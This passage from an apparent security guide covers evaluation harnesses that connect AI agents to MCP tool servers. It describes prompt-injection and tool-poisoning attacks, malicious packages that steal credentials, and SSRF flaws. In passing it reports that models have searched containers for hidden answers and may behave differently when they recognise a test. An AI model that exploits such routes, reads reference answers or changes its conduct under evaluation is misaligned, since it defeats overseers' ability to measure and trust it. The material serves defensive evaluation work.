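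An attacker who runs a server can also vary the text from call to call. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, but in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

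Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection than earlier versions, although Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan test.

Resistance to hostile instructions also doesn't help when nothing looks suspicious. The archive's new description contained only an exaggerated claim, and a duplicate tool name can send a call to the wrong server regardless of the model's choice. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents, and compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two older models. The newer models were somewhat better at resisting several kinds of misleading description, but attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on average.

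Filters outside the model can catch some attacks, but they also affect the model's score. When Zhang and colleagues added a classifier that blocks risky calls, the average attack success rate in MSB fell from 40.4% to 28.7%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 56.5% to 48.9%. GPT-5's task completion fell by 14 percentage points, while its attack success rate fell by only 4.

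Evaluators also have less reason than most users to rely on a model's resistance to manipulation, because they often test new or weak models and may not know how resistant a model is until the evaluation is over.

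## Vulnerable and malicious servers that reach the harness

A model that ignores every hostile instruction still can't protect the machine that runs the test. A local tool server is an ordinary program that starts before the model has read anything. It runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so it can open any file that user can open unless the evaluator isolates it. Some attacks begin earlier, while the package is installing.

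Some servers are malicious because someone published them, or one of their libraries, in order to steal. Others were published in good faith but have a flaw that an outsider can exploit. Pinning versions protects an evaluator from a later malicious release, but it keeps the evaluator on a flawed version even after the author has fixed the flaw.

### What a harness holds

| What the harness holds | Direct loss | Possible effect on scores |
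|---|---|---|
| Keys to model providers | A thief runs models at the evaluator's expense, including any unreleased ones the keys unlock | The thief uses up the quota, and later calls fail |
| Keys to tool accounts, such as GitHub | Private data in those accounts | The thief changes the records that tasks start from |
| Private tasks and reference answers | The test is no longer private | Later models may have seen the answers |
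| Scoring code | Outsiders learn how to pass without doing the task | An altered scorer can pass or fail any model |
| Logs and result files | Unpublished results leak | An intruder rewrites a score directly |
| Access to an internal network | A way into other systems | An intruder interferes with other evaluations |

This table is an inference from what harnesses store. The public accounts of the incidents described below don't report an altered benchmark score.

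A malicious server running under the same user account as the harness could alter a result without much difficulty. If a model failed Mei Davis's task, the server could change the 0 in the results file to a 1. It could also add the return to the shop's database before the scorer reads it, and the scorer would then record a pass on the database check. The transcript would still show that the model never made the return, but only someone who read it would notice. Publishing a hash of the record would not help if the server had altered the record before the evaluator computed the hash, but rerunning the task on a clean machine would help.

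### The malicious postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. A developer had copied an official server from Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. Fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server. Postmark had not published its server on npm, so everyone who installed the package from there got the imitation.

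The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that 20% of these were in active use and estimated that 300 organisations were affected, with 3,000 to 15,000 emails copied a day. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, presents these numbers as guesses.

A harness would probably not have detected the change. Koi found nothing else new in the release, so a comparison of tool definitions would have shown no difference. Each email call would have returned success to the model, and the score would have stayed the same. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have protected an evaluator, but a start command without a version could have fetched 1.0.16 on any new machine.

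*MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, is dated 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. The developer deleted the package from npm, but Koi points out that this did not affect copies people had already installed.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library for calling models from many providers, which many harnesses need to do. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build system. The attacker apparently bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly.

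The malicious code searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, where harnesses commonly keep model keys. It then sent what it found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

Version 1.82.7 of litellm stole data only after a program loaded the affected part of the library. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft, as Willison noted in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026).

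A user could also install the library without choosing it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the company, which sells AI research agents, received it as a dependency of an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor. FutureSearch noticed only because a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. On a machine with access to a Kubernetes cluster, which many organisations use to run containers, the malware also read the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every computer in it. If an evaluation runs its sandboxes on such a cluster, the malware could therefore compromise much more than one machine.

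LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but it advises anyone who installed the library without a fixed version between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems. People who used its official Docker image were safe because the image pins its dependencies. A lock file from the day before would have kept the malicious release out of an MCP server, but pinning only the server's own version would not have.

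LiteLLM, FutureSearch, Koi and Postmark don't name an evaluation team among the victims, but this is only weak evidence that evaluators escaped. None of the four published a list of victims, and a team whose keys were stolen might not know or might not announce it. FutureSearch reports minimal damage to itself and no leak of user data. The harm to harnesses is an inference, but a fairly safe one for LiteLLM, since the malware took credentials from any machine it ran on.

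### Server-side request forgery

People can exploit a flaw in a non-malicious server without involving a model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training guide for security testers, describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any program able to send them. For example, users may still be able to call a tool that the server only hides from them.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. Suppose an evaluator runs a web-reading tool on a machine inside the organisation's network, and another machine on that network stores the private test questions and accepts only internal requests. An outsider who can get the tool to request the questions' address may receive them in the tool's response. Many cloud machines also have an internal address that supplies temporary credentials,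 so an attacker may gain access to the evaluator's cloud account by the same method.

An attacker can sometimes use a redirect to send a tool to an internal address without choosing the address in the tool call. If a model requests a public web page that redirects there, a tool that follows redirects without checking them can reach the internal address even though the model's request was legitimate.

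On 6 October, Stanciuc wrote in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026) that five organisations had recently fixed flaws of this type in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all of the flaws.

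- **Google.** MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check the network address it was connecting to and did not properly restrict redirects. The flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses. It also added a guard against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one afterwards.
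- **JPMorgan.** A server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the original's good design was no guide to the copy.
- **Weaviate.** The company restricted one module's endpoint settings to Google's own API hosts.

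Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, and the five cases support that. The cases don't show how common the mistake is, because Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers Mohiuddin examined. Several details, including the severity of JPMorgan's flaw, come only from Mohiuddin, whereas Google's flaw has a public advisory. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal MCP servers still had open findings at the time.

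### The Langflow flaws of October 2026

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents and workflows, and it can offer those workflows as tools through MCP. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin about four flaws on 28 October 2026 and updated it the next day. The descriptions and severity ratings in the table are IBM's, as reported in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

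| Flaw | Severity (0–10) | Needs an account? | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Bypass security restrictions |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run any code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few privileges | Make Langflow's assistant produce or submit code that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain poorly protected credentials |

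According to IBM, attackers without an account could run code through "model context protocol tool enumeration", or listing the server's tools. Listing tools should not run any of them, but Trent (2026) offers a plausible explanation in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*. Langflow's automatic login gives anonymous callers administrator rights. A caller can then list the tools, find ones that create and run workflows, and use them to add and run code. Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testing, has a module that only connects without credentials and lists the tools.

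Automatic login was on by default in version 1.12.8. IBM's bulletin does not specify whether servers with it turned off are vulnerable. The two critical flaws were not in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 October, although six older Langflow flaws were.

An intruder on a Langflow server could damage an evaluation that used it in two ways, though no account of these flaws mentions an evaluation. The intruder could steal the model keys and tool credentials that, according to Trent, such servers often store. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) advises people whose servers were open to the internet to treat their stored keys as stolen and replace them. The intruder could also rewrite a workflow between two runs while keeping its name and description, and the evaluator would see only an unexplained change in the score.

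Another Langflow flaw, present before version 1.11.3, let a logged-in user reach another user's MCP server context because Langflow's cache didn't separate them properly, according to IBM. IBM describes this as a security flaw, but it might also mix up two parallel test runs and affect their results even without an attacker.

Version 1.13.0 fixed all four October flaws, and IBM offered no other remedy. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, lists a new flaw that affects every version up to and including 1.13.0 and lets a logged-in attacker read or alter data. An evaluator who upgraded in October and pinned 1.13.0 must either keep a known flaw or change the tool partway through a series of tests. If the update could affect results, rerunning the earlier models on the updated version would keep the scores comparable.

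### How common the flaws are

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the surveys that confirmed their findings. Its software scanned 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers for tools whose parameters could reach a dangerous function without adequate checks. It then had a language model write requests that might exploit the flaw, sent them to an agent connected to the server, and revised them according to how far they got. This confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, of which 67 had received official identifiers.

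One vulnerability was in Bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the file's path into a system command that ran with full privileges, so a specially written path could run other commands inside the container.

Sun and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0% for their software, against 24.6% to 43.1% for two existing tools. Their software reports a flaw only after a successful exploit, which helps explain the low rate. It missed 7.7% of flaws in the same comparison, while the other tools missed 63.8% to 73.1%.

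The 106 flaws amount to about one for every 376 repositories, but this is a poor estimate of the risk from an average server because the survey covered only command injection, SSRF and path traversal (in which a tool can be made to access files outside its permitted folder). It left out faulty authentication, which caused one of Langflow's critical flaws, and tools that run arbitrary commands by design.

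Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, reported a much higher number using a looser standard. Their software examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, written with a language model's help. People tested 150 of the reports, from 100 servers, in a sandbox and confirmed 124 (83%). Most of the 27,123 reports are unconfirmed, and Zha and colleagues warn against treating the total as the prevalence of vulnerabilities. One server can also account for many reports.

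About 31% of the reports involved a chain of tools that were each harmless alone. In one example, a server's command tool blocks file deletion, but its file-writing tool lets the caller save a script that deletes files, and the command tool then runs the script. Analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chains they tested, and in all 19, the last tool did not cause the damage when used alone. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewing tools one at a time is not enough.

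These flaws matter in an evaluation even without an outside attacker. The model being tested could pass by using the same chain, or a path traversal flaw, to read the reference answers. Neither survey tested this, but models have searched container images for hidden solutions.

*Exposed by Design*, a smaller study, confirmed 640 live servers on the internet and fully tested 414 of them. The study led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), also smaller, examined 119 official vulnerability records and found that only 24 concerned MCP, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 were rated high or critical in severity. The 24 records covered clients and development kits as well as servers, so a harness can be vulnerable through its own MCP software.

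### What the July 2026 specification changed

The July version of MCP removed some risks from the protocol and left others for server developers to handle. Akamai, a security vendor, analysed the specification a month before its release, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). Akamai credits the new version with removing risks posed by the old handshake and by unsolicited prompts from servers. Akamai's warnings concern possible attacks rather than actual incidents.

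SC Media also reports that the new version requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting programs limited access. But Zha and colleagues, writing in November, describe MCP's authorization as optional, and Trent notes that the protocol leaves authentication to each implementation. Evaluators should therefore check whether a remote server accepts anonymous calls.

| Feature | What can go wrong | What developers have to do |
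|---|---|---|
| State held by the client | A caller alters it to reach someone else's data | Verify that nobody has changed it and that it belongs to the caller |
| Metadata sent with each request | A caller adds entries that the server mistakes for permissions | Treat every entry as untrusted |
| Headers that repeat part of a request | The header and the body name different actions | Reject requests in which they differ |
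| Parameters copied into headers | Secrets appear in network logs | Keep secrets out of headers |
| Long-running tasks | A caller starts expensive work and leaves | Limit each caller's resources |

A server without sessions uses handles to find stored state, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that a handle works as a credential, because anyone who reads it in the conversation can use it. This is true only if the server doesn't also check who is calling. Evaluators who publish transcripts may expose handles that still work. The tested model writes the handles into its calls, so it could also try another customer's handle.

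**Mismatched headers.** A remote request names the tool in its body and can repeat the name in a header, which network filters can read more quickly than the body. Suppose a filter allows only `get_order`. An attacker could put that name in the header and `return_delivered_order_items` in the body. The filter would let the request through, and a server that didn't compare the two names would process a return. If the filter logged only headers, its log would show a harmless lookup.

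MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers supply interactive web pages, can expose users to malicious scripts. A harness that never displays these pages avoids the problem. The header risks apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. Stdio servers don't use headers, but the new version of the protocol doesn't limit which files they can read.

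## Isolating tool servers and limiting what they can reach

Evaluators have to limit a stdio server's access to files on the machine that runs it, usually by putting the server in a container. But a malicious server in a container could still send a real key to its author if it has the key and an open internet connection. Evaluators therefore need several defences, and each one leaves gaps.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
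|---|---|---|---|
| Run the server in a container or virtual machine | A malicious package reading the harness's keys, scorer and logs | Theft or changes inside the sandbox | Set-up work, slower tools |
| Restrict the network | Data going to an attacker's address, requests to internal machines | Data sent through permitted services | Tasks that need the open web fail |
| Use short-lived credentials with few permissions | Use of a stolen key after the test | Misuse during the test | A proxy or token service to maintain |
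| Use disposable accounts | Damage to real records | Damage to the current run's records | Accounts look new, and someone has to fill them with data |
| Offer fewer tools | Calls to tools the task doesn't need | Attacks through the remaining tools | The model has an easier choice |
| Log every call | Nothing during the run | Everything, but investigators can find the cause later | Storage, and secrets in the logs |

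### Why a tool can run outside its sandbox

An Inspect task can have a sandbox while its tools run outside it. According to *Sandboxing*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the harness, tool calls run in the evaluation's main process, and only the work that a tool requests through the `sandbox()` function runs in the sandbox.

The documentation's example is a file-listing tool whose Python code runs beside the harness, sends the command `ls` into the container and returns the output to the model. If the developer had used Python's function for listing files instead, the tool would have shown the model the evaluator's files, even though the task specified a Docker sandbox. Similarly, a tool server started with `mcp_server_stdio()` runs beside the harness whether or not the task has a sandbox. The evaluator has to use `mcp_server_sandbox()` to run it in a container.

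By design, the harness runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sends commands into the sandbox, so nothing runs there unless Inspect starts it. Keeping the harness outside also keeps the model keys and the scoring code out of the container. The container's output still returns to the harness, so an agent could use that output to attack Inspect's own code. AISI is considering how to protect against this.

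A folder shared between the host and a container can undo their separation. If an agent can write to the folder, it might change a configuration file and give later tasks more access than the evaluator intended. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders by default, although its checks don't cover containers that have special privileges or control over Docker itself. Read-only folders are safer but can still leak keys and passwords, since code projects often contain them.

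The server should also run in a separate container from the one where the model runs commands. If the server and the model share a container, a malicious server can alter files that the scorer will check, and the model may be able to read the server's key. Inspect supports several named containers per task, and `mcp_server_sandbox()` has an option for choosing one.

### Choosing the level of isolation

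AISI released its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025, with a protocol for deciding how much isolation an evaluation needs. The protocol considers three things separately:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the machine that runs it or damaging that machine.
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

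A single isolation scale from "loose" to "strict" would be a poor fit for tests that need different kinds of access. A test of web research might need broad network access but no code execution. A hacking test needs code execution and strong protection for the host, but its target can be another container with no internet connection.

The toolkit has three plugins. Docker Compose manages groups of containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes suits larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox runs virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. AISI intends technical leads and the senior people responsible for an evaluation to choose among them case by case.

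When the toolkit came out, AISI was mainly concerned that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure. A third-party server adds another source of risk, so evaluators should ask the same three questions about the server. A well-known Git server that works on a local repository needs no network access. A server from an unknown author may justify a virtual machine even if the model is weak.

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape its container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares two stronger options. gVisor handles most of a program's kernel requests in place of the host's kernel, and a virtual machine has its own kernel. gVisor barely slows pure computation, but programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A file server that finishes well within a task's time limit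 in an ordinary container could therefore exceed it under gVisor, and the failure would be counted against the model. Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory.

Running the server as an ordinary user helps but doesn't replace these measures. AISI warns evaluators not to rely on it against an adversarial model, because a capable model may gain full control of its container.

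### Restricting the network

Inspect turns off the network in the Docker configuration it generates. If evaluators supply their own configuration, theirs completely replaces the generated one. Someone who writes a configuration just to set a memory limit and forgets to include `network_mode: none` therefore gives the container internet access.

That setting also applies only to the container. The harness, custom tools that run beside it, and Inspect's web search tool can still use the network.

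Many servers need at least one outside service. Anthropic recommends cutting off the container's direct network access and sending its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards requests only to approved addresses. This would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen keys, because it sent them to an address that only resembled LiteLLM's. But it would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which added a hidden recipient to each email, because the copies left through Postmark's own service, which an evaluator testing the email tool would have had to allow.

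Even if a proxy allows only approved addresses, a malicious server may be able to send data out through one of them. If the proxy allows GitHub, for instance, the server could upload files to its author's GitHub account. Requests can also disguise their real destination from a proxy that checks only the site's name and doesn't decrypt the traffic.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has built stricter rules into Hawk, its platform for running Inspect evaluations. Hawk's isolation setting requires the exact name of each permitted host and rejects wildcards such as `*.example.com`. It also rejects the domains of two monitoring services that receive Hawk's own data. According to METR, evaluators using the "strict" level have to declare exceptions for internet access, graphics processors and tools that the model's provider runs. The configuration therefore also lists the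 gaps in the isolation.

### Keys and disposable accounts

A local server usually receives its key through an environment variable, where any code in the server can read it. The server can instead hold a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key after the request has left the container. A malicious server can still make requests with the key while the test is running, but it can't copy the key and use it later. The proxy can also restrict which requests it forwards.

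Hawk protects model keys in a similar way. The process that runs the evaluation sends its model calls through a proxy and identifies itself with a short-lived token, so it never holds the provider's key. Anyone who stole the token could use it only until it expired.

A credential's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. If a task only reads one code repository, its credential should grant read access to that repository and nothing else. If a task has to change data, the evaluator can create an account for the test and delete it afterwards. A model that obeys an injected instruction and cancels every order in a test shop then does no lasting harm, though it still fails the task.

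Disposable accounts are less realistic than established ones because they have little history and may have lower usage limits. The provider's abuse protection may also block them, as MultiVerse's developers warned.

### MCP's authorization rules

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a remote server can accept anonymous calls and still conform to the protocol. The authorization rules apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. Under the specification, stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment instead.

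HTTP servers that support authorization should use a procedure based on OAuth 2.1. If the shop ran on such a server, a harness would connect as follows:

1. The harness calls the shop's server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply leads the harness to a list of the authorization servers it trusts. An authorization server is the service that issues tokens.
2. The harness asks one of them for a token and names the shop as the place where it will use it. If a user's permission is needed, the user gives it here.
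3. The harness includes the token in every request. The shop has to check that the token was issued for it and reject any other.
4. If the harness tries something the token doesn't cover, such as a refund with a token for looking up orders, the shop should refuse and name the missing permission.

Because each token works at only one server, a malicious map server can't use the token it receives to access the shop server. The shop server also may not pass the harness's token to another service, so it needs its own credentials for its payment provider. Since July, the harness must also check that a reply came from the authorization server it expected, if that server identifies itself. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that the July refinements apply long-established OAuth practice to MCP and introduce no fundamentally new ideas.

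The fourth step can let earlier tasks in a long evaluation affect later ones. When a client asks for a missing permission, it is supposed to request its earlier permissions again as well, so its access grows. If tasks share a token, a model's attempt to issue a refund in task 12 could change what it is allowed to do in task 400. The specification lets a client that acts on its own behalf, without a user, stop instead of requesting more access. An evaluator can set the permissions before the run and treat every later refusal as final.

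The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules are poorly suited to unattended programs. In its roadmap, the project acknowledges that authorization assumes "a person with a browser" and that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. It plans to develop a standard way for agents to identify themselves.

Even perfect authorization only controls who may call a server. The shop could check the token correctly and still return a product review containing a hidden instruction, or run code that copies the order to a stranger. Everyone who installed `postmark-mcp` had a valid Postmark key. A valid token also doesn't mean that the call was a good idea. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, notes that a user consents once, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined.

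### Filtering tools and approving calls

Evaluators can filter tools in the harness or at a gateway. In the harness, Inspect's `mcp_tools()` function removes unwanted tools, along with any poisoned text in their definitions, before the model sees them, but the server's code still runs in full. A gateway, which is a proxy that can read MCP messages, can block calls before they reach the server. It can apply its rules to the tool name in a request's header if the server rejects requests whose header and body don't match.

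MCP recommends that a person be able to deny any tool call. This makes sense for a desktop assistant, because the user knows what they asked for, sees only a few calls and will notice if the assistant is about to email a stranger.

Approving every call is much harder for someone supervising a benchmark. A benchmark with 500 tasks and MCPMark's average of 17.4 calls per task would need 8,700 approvals per run. At ten seconds each, these would take about 24 hours, and five runs would take one person three working weeks. The reviewer would also need to know every task well enough to spot a wrong payment method in a call that otherwise looks normal. If the reviewer is more careful in the morning than in the evening, models tested at those times are also tested under different conditions.

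Fixed rules are more practical. AISI's *Tool Approval* describes how Inspect can approve some calls automatically, send others to a person and use the evaluator's own code to decide the rest. Rules for the shop could approve every lookup, allow returns only in the test database and stop the task if the model calls anything else.

Rules on tool calls can also affect scores. When Inspect rejects a call, it returns an explanation that the model can use to correct itself. If the model runs in an external agent program, one rejection discards all the calls in the same response, and three rejected responses in a row end the task. A model that often makes several calls at once would therefore lose more from a strict rule than a model that makes one call at a time.

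### Logging calls outside the server's reach

A log is useful evidence only if the server can't change it, so it should be kept outside the server's container. It also helps to keep two logs, one from the harness of what the model requested and received, and one from the proxy of what the server sent to the outside world. If a server contacts the internet when the model hasn't called it, that is worth investigating, and the harness's log alone would not show it.

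Some of Inspect's records are easy to misread. For outside agent programs, an approval in the log shows only that Inspect permitted a call, not that the call ran, and automatic approvals aren't logged. If a command produces more than 10 MB of output, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of it and still report success.

### From an open server to a contained one

The Google Maps example in Inspect's documentation shows how these defences can be combined. As written, the example uses `mcp_server_stdio()` and the unpinned `npx` command shown earlier to start the server on the same machine as the harness. It passes the evaluator's real Google key to the server in an environment variable and gives the model access to all the server's tools.

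A contained version uses three containers for each task. In outline, the Docker configuration is:

```
services:
  default:                # the model's own commands
    image: task-image@sha256:<digest>
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    network_mode: none
  maps:                   # the tool server
    image: maps-image@sha256:<digest>
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    networks: [inside]
  proxy:                  # the only container with the key
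    image: proxy-image@sha256:<digest>
    networks: [inside, outside]
    secrets: [maps_key]
networks:
  inside: {internal: true}
  outside: {}
secrets:
  maps_key: {file: /secure/maps_key}
```

The evaluator builds `maps-image` from Inspect's base image with a lock file, and the digests fix the contents of all three containers. The harness then starts the server in its container and offers the model two of its seven tools:

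```
maps_server = mcp_server_sandbox(
    command="mcp-server-google-maps",
    sandbox="maps",
    env={"GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY": "placeholder",
         "HTTPS_PROXY": "http://proxy:8080",
         "NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY": "1",
         "NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS": "/certs/proxy.pem"}
)
tools = mcp_tools(maps_server,
    tools=["maps_search_places", "maps_place_details"])
```

The proxy accepts requests only for Google's map service, decrypts them, replaces the placeholder with the real key and logs them. It has to decrypt them because the key is sent inside encrypted traffic. The last setting allows this by making the server trust the proxy's certificate. The evaluator should create a key just for this evaluation, restrict it to the map functions the tools need and give it a low spending limit.

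This set-up could easily break because the server runs on Node.js. According to Anthropic's guide, Node's standard function for web requests ignores proxy settings by default. The `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` setting changes that in Node 24 and later, but Inspect's example image installs Node 22. With that version, the server might try to contact Google directly and fail, because its network has no route out. The failure is safe, but an evaluator who didn't check its cause would wrongly record that the model couldn't find a comic book store.

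If the server's package were malicious, its code could read a placeholder key but no test answers, and it could not connect to its author's server. It could still return made-up shops, put instructions in its results or use up the key's quota. Both the package and Google would also receive every query the model sent.

Running three containers per task puts extra load on the machine. AISI advises evaluators to adjust Docker's network settings if they run more than 30 containers at once, and this design would use 33 for 11 parallel tasks.

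### How well defences against injected instructions work

None of the measures so far prevents a permitted tool from returning hostile text to the model. Some defences try to detect that text, but they have performed poorly in tests.

The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested missed more than half of the attack scenarios and flagged some harmless descriptions. If 5 out of 100 descriptions were hostile and the error rates stayed the same, the scanner would catch about two of them and flag about seven harmless ones, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false. That may be acceptable for an evaluator reviewing a dozen servers by hand, but automatically removing every flagged tool would mostly remove harmless ones.

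In relative terms, MSB's classifier for risky calls reduced successful attacks by 29% and user tasks completed under attack by 13%, but more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

Both tests used attacks prepared in advance, but real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a filter will stop attackers who adapt to it.

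A different approach is to limit what hostile text can do, assuming that it will get through. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other extracts information from untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every call against security rules.

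In Mei Davis's task, the first model would write a program that looks up her order, compares the two options and carries out the one that saves her more. An instruction in a product review could not add a cancellation, because the model that reads the review cannot cancel anything. Rewording an attack should help much less than it would against a filter, since the protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

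CaMeL does not remove every risk from third-party servers. A server can change which refund looks larger by reporting a false price, without giving any instruction. The first model, which plans the calls, also has to read the tool definitions to write its program, so a poisoned definition could reach it. Evaluators would still have to review the definitions and keep them from changing. The security company Sophos calls CaMeL and similar two-model designs promising but reports that no mainstream agent harness has adopted them.

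### How defences change what a test measures

CaMeL lowers scores by seven points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. If one laboratory tests its model with CaMeL and another tests without it, readers can learn little about the models from the comparison. Using the same defence for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a defence can affect some models more than others. MSB's classifier, for instance, lowered GPT-5's task completion by almost twice as many points as the average model's.

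The outer defences usually distort scores less. If the contained map server works properly, the model reads almost the same text as before. Filters, approval rules and shorter tool lists change what the model reads or can do, and they can raise or lower scores. In an experiment described earlier, a single distracting tool lowered a small model's score by almost 5 points, so removing such tools for security would make the test easier.

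An evaluator can measure these effects by running a sample of tasks on trusted copies of the servers, with and without each defence. The record of the run should include the type of sandbox, the permitted addresses, the version and settings of any filter, and the number of calls that the defences blocked for each model. If a model's calls were blocked 200 times, the model may have been reckless or under attack, and readers need to know about the blocked calls before they can investigate which.

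A sandbox can also affect models that never run into its restrictions. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* warns that a very bare environment can reveal to an agent that it is being tested, and the agent may then behave differently. An evaluator can make the sandbox look used by adding ordinary files and records that contain no real secrets.
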